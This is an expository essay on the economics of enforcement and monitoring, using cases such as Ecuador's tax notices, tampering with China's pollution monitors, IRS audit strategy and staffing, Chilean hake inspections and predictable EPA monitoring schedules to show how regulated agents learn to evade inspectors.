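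The worst-paid employees are the most tempted to inform, because they have little tax to evade and so benefit least from the scheme. A firm that wants to cheat therefore has a reason to pay everyone about the same. Its best-qualified employees may not accept that, since they can earn more elsewhere.

Rewards can also be too generous. If the fine equals the evaded tax, a reward above 50% would let employees evade tax together, then report themselves and end up paying less than honest taxpayers.

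A bigger difficulty is that people who inform on colleagues can suffer for it. If the employee in the ten-person firm also expected to lose 15 by having to find a new job, they would stay silent, and the firm would need 12 employees before anyone had a reason to talk. Kleven and colleagues mention another scheme that would work in theory with only two people. The government would pick one whistleblower at random, forgive that person's tax and fine, and pay them a small share of what the others owed. They doubt that it would work in practice, because a small reward would not make up for a lost job. Criminal gangs can discourage informers much more strongly by threatening violence.

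Some governments seek information from people who have less to lose by giving it. Japan lets laid-off workers claim unemployment benefits even if their employer never paid the contributions, and their claims reveal which employers didn't pay.

Rewards for employees who report wrongdoing are useful to an enforcer that understands people less well than the agent does. The enforcer doesn't have to predict which employee will talk, but the agent has to be right about all of them. The agent's best defence is to operate without employees who know what it is doing, which is easier in a small accounting scheme than in a factory.

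### What Ecuador's firms did when the tax authority saw their sales

The main objection to this view is that agents will move their violations to wherever the enforcer still can't see. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied a clear example in Ecuador, where the tax authority began to use third-party information on a large scale in 2011. The authority added up what each firm's customers said they had bought from it, along with card payments, exports and bank interest, and compared the total with the revenue the firm had declared. In 24% of company tax returns, declared revenue was lower than this total.

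In 2011 and 2012, the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices asking firms to correct returns they had already filed. Only 10% to 20% of the firms did so in each round. Some emails never arrived, but most of the firms seem to have ignored them. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a firm for not responding only if it had delivered the notice in person, which it could not afford to do for thousands of firms. (Whether enforcers act on what they know is a problem of its own, which comes next.)

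The firms that did respond reacted precisely to what the authority knew. In two of the three rounds, the notice included the third-party figure, and 36% of the firms that amended their returns changed their reported revenue to exactly that figure. Firms that raised their reported revenue did so by an average of 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. In the first round, the notice mentioned a discrepancy without giving its size, and firms raised their reported revenue by only 36 cents per dollar.

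These firms had evidently underestimated how much the authority could see. The third-party figure was too low in most cases because it left out most cash sales to consumers, so a firm that matched it exactly was probably still hiding whatever the authority had missed. The notices with figures showed every firm the smallest revenue it could safely declare, which a very well-informed agent would have worked out for itself.

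The firms then raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. After both adjustments, taxable profit rose by only 3.7 cents per dollar of discrepancy. In a sample notice, a firm had declared revenue of $190,500 and the authority's figure was $255,300. By these averages, that firm would have added about $60,000 to its revenue and $58,000 to its costs. The extra profit of about $2,400 would bring in at most $600 in tax at the 25% rate.

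Some of these added costs may have been real. Officials chose whom to audit partly by looking for low profit relative to revenue, so a firm that hid half of its sales had a reason to hide real costs too, so as to look like a smaller business with a normal profit rate. In 26% of returns, firms had declared lower costs than third parties had reported for them. But the firms mostly added costs that are hard to check, most often "Other Administrative Costs". Carrillo and colleagues also reject the idea that firms were just correcting careless mistakes. More than half of the discrepancies were above $50,000, and 28% of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue.

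In a brief on their results, Carrillo and colleagues concluded that third-party reporting alone is unlikely to help low-income countries collect much more tax, although it could become useful as it covers more transactions and authorities get better at checking the rest.

### Whether the unseen part can be made small enough

Partial information may achieve little by itself, as the objection shows, but it can also make inspections more effective. Suppose an agent can gain 5 either by hiding sales or by inventing costs, and the enforcer can inspect only 30% of the time. If the enforcer splits its inspections evenly, it checks each item 15% of the time, which is below the 20% threshold, so the agent violates. Once customers' reports cover sales, the enforcer can use all its inspections on costs and check them 30% of the time. The agent then complies on both, provided that inspectors can recognise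 invented costs. If they recognise only half of them, the effective rate falls to 15% and the agent invents costs.

Ecuador's tax authority had third-party reports but lacked the staff for the inspections. Denmark's had less to inspect because third parties reported most people's income in full. Third-party reporting therefore seems to work best when it covers nearly everything and auditors know how to search the few places where an agent could still hide something.

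Governments have tried to close one large gap by exchanging bank information. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published in 2014, banks identify accounts that belong to residents of other countries and report them to their own government, which passes the information on each year. More than 100 countries take part. A depositor who once needed only a discreet bank now needs one that will misreport, and many of the bank's employees could reveal the misreporting. But the standard covers only financial accounts, so it misses assets such as a house that someone owns directly in another country. The United States has not joined and runs a separate system. An evader who knows these rules can move money into assets or countries that the standard does not cover.

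Gaps in coverage can also distort what enforcers do. In 2003, China's central government installed several hundred water-monitoring stations and began using their readings to decide which local officials to promote. A station can detect only pollution from upstream. According to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, officials tightened the rules for factories just upstream of the stations and neglected those just downstream. The upstream factories became much less productive, while the downstream factories kept polluting.

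### Monitors that the agent can reach

Nobody can bribe or frighten a machine that collects information, but the agent may be able to interfere with it. China's air-pollution monitors are the best-studied case. The central government rewarded city officials for cleaner air, but local environmental bureaus collected the readings and submitted them with no outside check. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number.

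Starting in 2012, the government connected the stations to a network that sends their readings to the central authorities in real time. The system raises an alert if nearby stations give inconsistent results. A daily figure also requires at least 20 hours of data, up from 12, so a bureau can no longer leave out half a day of bad readings.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared the readings just before and just after each city's stations switched to the new system. Reported levels of PM10, particles no more than ten micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. The instruments that measured PM10 had not changed, and satellite measurements showed no jump in pollution on those dates.

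The 35% is a share of the average after automation, so cities had previously been leaving out about a third of the pollution. Greenstone and colleagues found clear under-reporting in only 33 of the 74 cities for which they could make separate estimates. It tended to be worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air.

Automation stopped officials from rewriting the numbers, but they could still change the air that the instruments sampled. Some sprayed water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low.

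In 2016, the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It paid the firms itself and gave each one cities in several provinces, so that none would grow too close to local officials. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began to buy other goods and services from the firm that ran their monitors. The probability that a city gave its monitoring firm a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase occurred only in cities whose party secretary was still young enough for promotion.

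After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported about 6% less fine-particle pollution, while satellite measurements did not change. The city also became more lenient. Fisman and colleagues estimate that polluters within 15 kilometres of a station became 44% less likely to be penalised for air pollution, relative to polluters farther away. By their rough calculation, collusion undid 65% to 130% of what the 2016 reform had achieved in the cities that signed.

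Cities chose whether and when to sign, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. A city might have bought from the firm it already knew for an innocent reason, such as wanting compatible equipment. But Fisman and colleagues checked one of the monitoring contracts, and none of the equipment it listed came from the six firms. An innocent purchase also wouldn't explain why the stations' readings fell when the satellite readings did not.

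The central government had foreseen that cities might pressure whoever ran their monitors and had removed the obvious means, but the cities created a new one. In the terms used earlier, they brought the monitor into the collusion by giving it a share of the gains. Only a few people at each firm would have had to know.

Auditors of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had this conflict of interest because the factories chose and paid them. In a two-year field experiment, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* found that under the usual system auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. When the experimenters changed the system to reward accurate reports, auditors reported more truthfully and the factories cut their pollution. The enforcer did not have to add a penalty, because the auditors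 were already visiting the factories and only needed a reason to report what they found.

An agent with access to a monitor can also turn it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked for this in the United States, where local agencies run many of the air monitors that show whether their area meets federal standards. A monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

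This trick requires the agency to forecast which days will be bad, but the enforcer can defeat it without a forecast. It could treat every missing reading as a bad one, which would remove the reason to switch the monitor off but would also penalise genuine breakdowns. Mu and colleagues consider filling the gaps with estimates or remote sensing instead. Satellites are much less precise than monitors on the ground, but city officials can't tamper with them. In both of the Chinese air studies, satellite data helped the researchers expose false readings without knowing how any particular city had produced them.

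## Whether the enforcer will carry out its threat

Ecuador's tax authority sent notices to thousands of firms that it could not afford to pursue. An agent that models its enforcer well will look for threats like these, which cost the enforcer too much to carry out.

A promise to keep inspecting an agent that complies raises the same doubt, because the enforcer saves money by breaking it.

### Audits of honest people

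A tax authority can read people's returns before deciding whom to audit. In *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, Reinganum and Wilde (1985) compared random audits with a cut-off rule, under which the authority audits only people who report an income below some threshold. They found that random audits never do better than the best cut-off rule. If the tax and the fine are fixed sums, a cut-off rule is the cheapest way to make everyone report truthfully.

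Some cheating survives when the tax rises with income. Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein (1998), in *Tax Compliance*, give an example in which incomes are spread evenly between $20,000 and $40,000 and the tax rate is 30%. An audit costs $500, and an evader who is caught pays the missing tax plus a penalty of twice that amount. The authority can afford to audit 20% of returns. Its best policy is to audit a third of the people who report less than $32,000 and nobody else. (The article prints the threshold as 36, in thousands, but only 32 fits its own budget and revenue figures.)

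Someone who earns $28,000 and reports $27,000 has a two-thirds chance of saving $300 and a one-third chance of paying a $600 penalty, so lying gains nothing on average. People who earn less than the $32,000 threshold therefore report honestly. Someone who earns $40,000 reports $32,000 and saves $2,400 with no risk of an audit.

*The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 Caltech magazine article about this research, points out that such a policy audits only people who have no incentive to lie. In the example, the audits cost an average of $100 per return and recover nothing, leaving the authority with $8,420 per return. Once the returns are in, the authority could cancel the audits and save the $100. But if taxpayers expected this, they would all report $20,000, and the authority would collect only $6,000 per return.

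### Auditing only when it pays

Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, called such announcements "empty threats" and built a model without them. Taxpayers file first, and the authority then audits only if it expects to make money by doing so. Some taxpayers are always honest, and the rest, called strategic taxpayers, cheat when it pays.

The running example fits this model if a person with a high income can save 5 in tax by reporting a low one, and pays 25 in total if an audit exposes the lie. An audit costs the authority 5, and it keeps whatever it recovers. It therefore audits low reports only if at least one in five is false. Let q be the share of taxpayers with a high income and ρ the share who are strategic. If a strategic person with a high income lies with probability α, the share of low reports that are false is

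ρqα / (ρqα + 1 − q).

In equilibrium, one in five low reports is false, and the authority audits 20% of low reports, which leaves strategic taxpayers indifferent between lying and honesty. If half of all taxpayers have a high income, a strategic taxpayer with a high income lies with probability α = 0.25/ρ, where ρ is the share of taxpayers who are strategic. When ρ is below 25%, too few low reports are false to make auditing worthwhile, even if every strategic taxpayer with a high income lies.

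| Strategic share of taxpayers | How often they lie if their income is high | Audit rate for low reports | Liars per 100 taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 20% | 12.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 12.5 |
| 30% | 83% | 20% | 12.5 |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 10 |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 2.5 |

Above the 25% mark, the number of liars does not depend on how many people are willing to lie, a result Graetz and colleagues call provocative. The bottom rows matter more for an unusually capable agent. If nearly everyone who resembles it is honest, an authority that audits to raise revenue will not audit it, and it can cheat every time.

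A tax authority that faces few strategic taxpayers might not want to stop them from lying even if it could commit to auditing. If 5% of taxpayers are strategic, the audits needed to deter every lie would cost 0.5 per taxpayer, while the lies would cost only 0.125 in lost revenue. An enforcer will pay to deter a rare violator only if it cares about violations for some reason other than lost revenue.

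The model allows only two incomes, so a taxpayer hides either everything or nothing. *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1984) lets income take any value in a range. Within a group of similar taxpayers, everyone then underreports, but those with higher incomes underreport by less. The authority checks low reports harder than high ones.

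Andreoni and colleagues describe a simpler version in which everyone hides the same amount, just enough to make an audit worth its cost. In their example, an audit recovers $900 in tax and penalties for each $1,000 of hidden income, so a $500 audit breaks even when a taxpayer hides about $556. If the authority has so few auditors that each dollar spent on audits has to bring in six, everyone hides about $3,333.

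With the budget in the example, the calculated revenue per return is $7,520 if the authority cannot commit and $8,420 if it can. Full honesty without any audits would bring in $9,000, so losing the power to commit raises the shortfall from $580 to $1,480.

Neither kind of model describes real tax systems well. If authorities followed a known cut-off rule, audits would find only honest people. But when the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) thoroughly audited a random sample of 1988 returns, about 40% of households had paid too little and 7% had paid too much. If honest mistakes are equally common in both directions, about a third of households underpaid on purpose. The models without commitment fit this finding better, but many authorities seem to concentrate on returns below some cut-off, as the models with commitment predict.

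### Fines that the agent cannot pay

Graetz and colleagues found that eliminating evasion in their model would take an infinite fine, but they assumed that tax and fines together could not exceed a person's income. The legal economist Steven Shavell examined this kind of limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone who cannot pay a judgment in full treats it as equal to everything they own, so increasing it further does not change their behaviour.

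Suppose the fine in the running example is 100, and the agent still has its gain of 5 when the enforcer collects. The agent can lose at most that gain plus its other assets.

| Other assets | Most the agent can lose | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 25 | 20% |
| 45 | 50 | 10% |

An agent with nothing else to lose does at least as well by violating as by complying, even if inspection is certain. If it can also spend or hide the gain before the enforcer arrives, it does better by violating.

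An agent can deliberately reduce the assets that a fine can reach. A company with assets of 20 could move 10 of them to a sister company that the fine does not reach, which would raise the inspection rate needed to deter it from 20% to 33%. The enforcer might see only the nominal fine of 100 and believe that a rate of 6% is more than enough.

One remedy is to require a deposit before the agent may start the regulated activity. The agent then can't move the money out of reach, and the threat is more believable because the enforcer only has to keep money it already holds.

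### Bluffs and real commitments

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that a threat works only on someone who receives and understands it. This is why small children are hard to control with threats, and why an adult can sometimes gain by being impossible to reach. An agent that understands its enforcer thoroughly lacks this protection.

Suppose an enforcer announces that it will inspect 30% of the time. An ordinary agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the enforcer will do so and a 30% chance that it will never inspect. The agent therefore puts the risk of inspection at 21%, and complies. A second agent can tell whether the enforcer will carry out its threat. As before, an inspection lowers the enforcer's payoff by 5 and a violation lowers it by 10.

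| | Agent that is 70% sure | Agent that knows |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer keeps its word | Complies; enforcer loses 1.5 | Complies; enforcer loses 1.5 |
| Enforcer never inspects | Complies; enforcer loses nothing | Violates; enforcer loses 10 |

Bluffing is the enforcer's best policy against the first agent but its worst against the second. An enforcer that really can commit, however, prefers the second agent, because it could then cut inspections to just over 20% and lose only about 1. The first agent would start violating once the announced rate fell below about 29%.

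Steven Brams, a political scientist, found a sharper version of this in *Superior Beings* (1983), which uses game theory to study how an all-knowing being would fare against ordinary people. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each driver ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets 1.

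Suppose one driver, the predictor, can predict the other's choice, and the other driver knows it. The other driver reasons that going straight will make the predictor swerve, which is worth 4, while swerving will let the predictor go straight, which is worth only 2. So the other driver goes straight, and the predictor foresees this and has to swerve. Brams called this the paradox of omniscience.

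The paradox helps an enforcer only if its choice is final before the agent acts. Suppose a regulator threatens to close a large bank if it breaks a rule, although the closure would damage the economy the regulator is supposed to protect. If the regulator can decide after the violation, it will prefer to back down, and a bank that predicts this will break the rule. The same bank will comply if a law closes it automatically for a violation and the regulator cannot stop the closure.

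### Reputation

An enforcer with no such law behind it may still carry out its threat to protect its reputation. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied one long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones. If the short-lived players think there is even a small chance that the long-lived player always acts in a certain way, the long-lived player can make them expect that behaviour by sticking to it.

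Suppose each new agent can see what happened to earlier ones, and all of them start out believing there is a 1% chance that the inspector checks every time. An agent violates only if it puts the risk of inspection at 20% or less. If it puts the risk that low and is inspected anyway, Bayes's rule multiplies the probability that the inspector always checks by at least five. That probability rises to at least 5% after the first such inspection and at least 25% after the second, which is above the 20% limit for violating. An inspector that does check every time will therefore face at most two violations.

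A reputation for inspecting every time is expensive because each inspection costs 5. The enforcer would rather have a reputation for inspecting at random 21% of the time, but this takes far longer to earn. Agents would need to see about 6,600 occasions before the difference between 21% and 20% was twice the standard error. If the enforcer inspected 30% of the time, about 84 occasions would be enough to distinguish its rate from 20% by the same test. An enforcer without a track record may therefore have to inspect more often than it would if agents believed it.

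This kind of reputation depends on the agents being unsure what kind of enforcer they face. An agent certain that the enforcer is an ordinary cost-cutter starts with a zero probability that it is any other kind, and multiplying zero by five leaves it at zero.

A well-informed agent might still expect the enforcer to keep inspecting out of self-interest. Suppose the enforcer has promised to inspect at a 21% rate, and agents will permanently stop believing it if it ever skips an inspection that the draw called for. Skipping saves 5 once, but it raises the enforcer's loss on each later occasion from 1.05 to 5, the amount it loses without commitment. If the enforcer expects at least two more occasions and cares about each as much as the present one, it loses more by skipping than it saves.

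However, the agents have to be able to notice when the enforcer skips an inspection, and a skipped inspection looks the same as a random draw that didn't call for one. This is another argument for the public randomising device that von Stengel suggested for treaties, since it would let the agents see the result of the draw.

The relationship must also have no known end. On the last occasion, the enforcer gains nothing later by keeping its word, so the agent expects it to inspect only if that inspection is worthwhile in itself. Nothing the enforcer does on the occasion before can change this, so it gains nothing later by keeping its word then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier occasion. An agent that knows when an inspectorate will close, or when its head will leave, may be able to ignore the inspectorate's promises well before that date.

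### What holds real enforcers to their policies

Schelling noted that one can make a threat believable by handing it to someone who will want to carry it out. Andreoni and colleagues describe a model by Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee that applies this idea to taxes. The government rewards the tax authority for meeting its audit budget target if audits produce no fines, and in proportion to the fines if they do. The authority then wants to audit anyone who departs from the honest equilibrium, and taxpayers know it. The government has to commit only to a payment formula that everyone can check, not to a list of audits. The drawback is corruption, which has often followed when governments paid tax collectors this way.

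Comparing tax returns with employers' reports costs so little that a tax authority has little reason to stop. Caltech calls these automatic checks the closest the IRS comes to commitment. In fiscal year 2025, the IRS closed 987,460 cases that began with a mismatch between a return and these reports, about twice the number of audits it closed.

Random audits are much harder to sustain. According to Andreoni and colleagues, the thorough random audits of the 1980s brought in only $289 each on average, compared with more than $5,500 for an ordinary audit. The IRS used the random audits mainly to learn which returns to pick for ordinary audits, but it still cancelled those planned for 1994 returns during budget cuts.

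A published rule limits an enforcer only as much as its wording does. After Congress gave the IRS more money in 2022, the US Treasury promised not to raise audit rates above "recent" levels for people with incomes below $400,000. Tax Policy Center's *Details Emerge On How The IRS Will Navigate The $400K Pledge* recounts that "recent" later became "historical", which let the IRS choose a year with more audits as the baseline.

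The pledge also made it safer to report a low income, whereas Reinganum and Wilde's cut-off rule makes it risky. NYU Law's *Examining IRS Commissioner Werfel's remarks on audit rates* (2023) warned that people might underreport their income to get below $400,000 if they expected audits below that level to stay very rare. The IRS chose to measure income before losses and deductions, so inventing deductions would not have put someone under the threshold.

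Most tax authorities don't publish their audit rules. The IRS ranks returns with a secret formula, which makes it harder for evaders to tailor their returns to avoid an audit. But a commitment to an audit rule has no value if taxpayers don't know about it, and in surveys, most have little idea how their chance of an audit depends on what they report. Secrecy probably hides the rule better from ordinary taxpayers than from large tax advisory firms, which see how the IRS treats thousands of clients.

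### How far enforcement has lapsed in the United States

The IRS audited 4.75% of individual tax returns in 1965, 0.8% in 1990 and 1.7% in 1995. *IRS Audit Statistics 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agency's figures, puts the rate at 0.36% for tax years 2015 to 2023, although the IRS may still audit some of the later returns.

Rich people face more audits. For tax year 2021, the latest that the agency treats as complete, IRS's *Compliance presence* gives these rates:

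| Income | Audit rate |
|---|---|
| $1 million to $5 million | 0.9% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 3.9% |
| $10 million or more | 6.6% |

The civil penalty for fraud is 75% of the missing tax. Even in the top group, someone who evades a dollar of tax on income that nobody else reports can expect to pay back about 12 cents if every audit finds the evasion and leads to the fraud penalty. But in 1995, only 4.1% of the taxpayers whose bills the IRS revised after an audit received any penalty for misconduct. This estimate leaves out the risk of prison for fraud, but the IRS completed only 1,085 criminal investigations into taxes on legal income in 2025.

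Those audit rates mostly reflect the agency as it was before it lost much of its staff. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026), from the inspector general who oversees the IRS, counts 31,273 departures between January 2025 and January 2026, including about a third of the agents who carry out audits. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* gives the number of staff who audit returns and collect debts:

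| Date | Audit and collection staff |
|---|---|
| End of fiscal year 2023 | 20,098 |
| End of fiscal year 2024 | 27,217 |
| End of fiscal year 2025 | 19,612 |
| January 2026 | 17,517 |

The IRS hired thousands of people with its 2022 funding, then lost more than that within about 15 months. An agent that took the expansion as a lasting commitment would have been wrong.

The IRS division that audits small businesses and the self-employed, whose income third parties often don't report to the agency, started no new audits from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the agency as a whole began about 30% fewer audits of individuals that year. It still closed 497,621 audits, nearly as many as the 505,514 it closed the year before, because many had begun earlier. Someone who followed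 only the published count of closed audits would have missed most of the decline, but a tax adviser with many self-employed clients could have noticed that they were no longer getting audit letters.

It is too early to tell how much evasion the cuts have caused. Total tax revenue was 13.2% higher in fiscal 2025 than two years before, but it depends far more on incomes than on audits. *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, a Reuters story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, reports that enforcement revenue fell by 5% in fiscal 2025. Treasury officials told Reuters that it then rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026. But most enforcement revenue comes from unpaid bills, and audits can take years to bring in money.

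Graetz and colleagues give a reason to think compliance could drop suddenly when an audit budget shrinks. Suppose half of all taxpayers have a high income, and an authority can audit 22 of every 100 taxpayers and commits to using every audit on low reports. Even if everyone reports a low income, each faces a 22% risk of an audit, which is enough to make honesty the better choice in the running example. With 18 audits, the risk is 36% if everyone is honest but only 18% if everyone with a high income lies, so either behavior can persist. If the authority also cannot commit, it would stop auditing if everyone were honest, so all the strategic taxpayers lie. Graetz and colleagues think this collapse comes largely from assuming only two incomes. In their models with a range of incomes, evasion rises more gradually as the budget shrinks.

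Even a taxpayer who knew about the 2025 pause could not be sure of avoiding an audit. The IRS usually has three years after receiving a return to audit it, so anyone who cheated on a return filed in April 2025 also had to predict how many auditors the agency would have in 2028.

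## Whether agents can learn when inspectors come

A market trader selling illegal fish only has to guess whether inspectors will come this week, and learns within days whether the guess was right, whereas someone who cheats on a tax return has to guess how many auditors there will be in three years. In theory, repeated guessing doesn't help the trader predict visits if the enforcer chooses each inspection date independently at random, because there is no pattern to find. But many enforcers follow a timetable, and even a random visit shows the trader how inspectors search.

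### Illegal fish in Chile

Hake is a cheap and popular fish in Chile, and overfishing has left it critically threatened. The government bans catching and selling it every September, when it breeds. The small crews that catch much of it are scattered along the coast and hard to police, so it is easier to look for illegal hake in the outdoor markets that sell it.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, report a trial they ran with Chile's national fish service during the ban. According to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary from the research network to which Mobarak belongs, they randomly assigned 106 "circuits", groups of vendors who move together from market to market, to inspections, a consumer information campaign, both or neither. Inspectors confiscated any hake they found and fined the vendor $200. The campaign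 used letters, fliers and posters to tell people living near the markets about the ban and the decline of the hake. The researchers also randomized whether inspectors visited a circuit once or twice a week, and whether they came on a regular or an unpredictable schedule.

Official inspections could not measure the results, since vendors had every reason to hide hake from officials. The researchers instead sent mystery shoppers, trained surveyors who looked like ordinary customers and tried to buy hake. J-PAL's *Engaging consumers to promote sustainable fishing in Chile* gives preliminary figures:

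| | Share of vendors selling hake |
|---|---|
| Ordinary month | about 70% |
| Ban, no intervention | 30% |
| Ban, information campaign | 20% |
| Ban, inspections | 15% |

Inspections and the campaign each reduced the amount of hake on open display by more than 60%. But some vendors hid their hake and sold it to customers who asked, and others sold frozen hake that they claimed had been caught legally in August. When the researchers included hidden and frozen fish, they found that the campaign had reduced availability by a little over 30%, and J-PAL's *Information and enforcement to reduce overfishing* puts the effect of inspections in the same range. An agency that counted only the fish on display would have overestimated the reduction by a factor of about two.

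Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found that inspections cut sales substantially only when vendors could not anticipate them. More frequent visits failed because vendors responded with more hiding and freezing. Sales fell most where inspectors came unpredictably and only once a week.

The comparison between schedules rests on small numbers. Even if two thirds of the circuits received inspections, each of the four schedules covered fewer than 20. However, the researchers chose these comparisons before seeing the results. The trial's public registration, *Enforcement and Information Interventions to Protect Chilean Hake Fish* (Gonzalez and Mobarak, 2015), lists frequency and predictability as things they would vary. They filed it ten days after the visits began, but well before the ban ended.

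The information campaign reduced what a vendor could earn by selling hake, without changing the chance of detection. In neighbourhoods without the campaign, 49% of consumers said they had bought hake during the ban. Where it ran, the campaign lowered that share by 27.5 percentage points. People who have just read that buying hake is harmful may not admit buying it, so the mystery shoppers' results are more reliable. Even a vendor who predicts inspections perfectly can't sell hake to people who don't want it. In the running example, if such a campaign cut the gain from a violation from 5 to 2, the inspection rate needed to deter it would fall from 20% to 8%.

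By early estimates, the campaign also cost less than inspections, at $3.78 for each fish saved compared with $4.48. J-PAL ranks the campaign as more cost-effective than inspections overall, but less cost-effective than inspections that are unpredictable and infrequent. That may be why Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, in the 2021 revision of their full paper, call the campaign only "almost as cost-effective". The fish service has repeated the campaign every year since 2016 and has made its inspections less predictable.

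### What each visit teaches

Inspecting more often could deter less. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak favour the explanation that vendors learn from every visit. A vendor who sees inspectors check the display but not the van learns to hide the hake in the van.

In the running example, suppose inspections find every violation at first, but each inspection the agent watches lowers the discovery probability by about 10%. If the enforcer inspects 40% of the time, the expected sanction starts at 10, twice the gain of 5. The agent therefore complies until the discovery probability has halved, which takes about 7 inspections, or 17 occasions. If the enforcer inspects 80% of the time, the expected sanction starts at 20, and the discovery probability has to fall to a quarter before the agent stops complying. That takes 14 inspections, but they also happen over about 17 occasions, so doubling the inspection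 rate produces no extra compliance.

| Inspection rate | Inspections before the agent starts violating | Occasions before the agent starts violating |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 14 |
| 40% | 7 | 17 |
| 54% | 10 | 18 |
| 80% | 14 | 17 |
| 100% | 16 | 16 |

If a is the inspection rate and the discovery probability after n inspections is e^(−0.1n), the agent complies for ln(5a)/(0.1a) occasions. This period is longest when a is e/5, or about 54%, and inspecting more often than that makes the first violation happen sooner. The best rate doesn't depend on how fast the agent learns, but an agent that learns twice as fast starts violating in half the time.

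Okat (2016), in *Deterring fraud by looking away*, similarly argued that an auditor should switch between methods at random, because people who face the same method many times may learn to exploit its weaknesses. In the extreme case, Okat found that an auditor can do better by refusing to audit, even if audits cost nothing.

The Chilean results fit this theory, but they don't show exactly what the vendors learned. A vendor who sees inspectors twice a week has more chances to study their methods and to spot a pattern in the dates of their visits.

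Agents can learn from their own violations too. In *Fraud Power Laws*, Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2024) model a manager who falsifies a company's earnings without knowing how good the monitor is. Each undetected fraud lowers the manager's opinion of the monitor's ability, so the next fraud is bigger. They suggest this is why so many detected accounting frauds are enormous.

Suppose an agent thinks its inspector is equally likely to detect 30% of violations or none. It estimates the risk of detection at 15%, which is below the 20% threshold, so it violates. After five undetected violations, its estimate falls to about 4% by Bayes's rule. An agent with an initial estimate above 20% would never have violated, so it would not have learned this. This gives an enforcer a reason to be strict with newcomers.

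### A published calendar

American polluters can often look up the inspection dates, because the government publishes them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of small particles in outdoor air, and counties that exceed the limits face expensive restrictions on industry. Running a particle monitor every day costs about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for running it one day in six. Many sites therefore monitor the air only one day in six, on dates that the EPA announces at the end of the previous year.

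Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure pollution around 1,193 of these sites on the other five days. Pollution was level across those days and 1.6% higher than on the monitored day, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

Hardly anything else runs on a six-day cycle, so the monitoring calendar is the obvious explanation. Two further checks support it. There was no gap around sites that monitor every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly follow the same calendar but measure pollutants with no legal limit.

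Zou also looked at 490 monitoring sites that closed. The national calendar still showed which days they would have monitored. After the sites closed, the gap of about 2.1% disappeared because pollution rose on those days and barely changed on the rest. Polluters had therefore been cutting back on monitored days, rather than shifting pollution to the days in between. Even predictable monitoring had made the air a little cleaner one day in six, but the EPA wrongly assumed that the other five days were equally clean.

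A 1.6% response is small for agents that knew every inspection date a year ahead, but it is an average that includes many times and places where nobody had a reason to cut back. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when the level had been far below it.

Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which pollute heavily but often run below full capacity, so they could more easily adjust for a single day. The satellite passes over only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., so it would also have missed cutbacks at other hours.

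Factories rarely see the previous month's readings, which suggests that someone else was helping to coordinate the cutbacks. Local governments do see the readings, and they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings can't have been the main method. But it does show that local governments, which are responsible for meeting the standard, used their knowledge of the monitoring schedule.

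At sites that monitored one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. More frequent monitoring seems to have helped in the United States, although it backfired in Chile. One likely reason is that the American polluters already knew all the dates, so extra monitoring doubled the number of days on which they had to cut back without teaching them anything new.

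The comparison is imperfect because the EPA tends to monitor dirtier areas more often. Zou also found a gap at the one-in-three sites far from any daily monitor. Random dates would remove the advance warning without requiring more samples, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle because random dates would be harder to administer.

### Monitors that stop on bad days

The agencies that Mu and colleagues studied could change their monitoring when pollution rose, instead of having to fit pollution to the monitoring schedule. The case that prompted the research began in September 2013, when officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey in political revenge. While traffic backed up, the monitor in nearby Jersey City stopped recording for 13 days, its longest break in ten years. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction.

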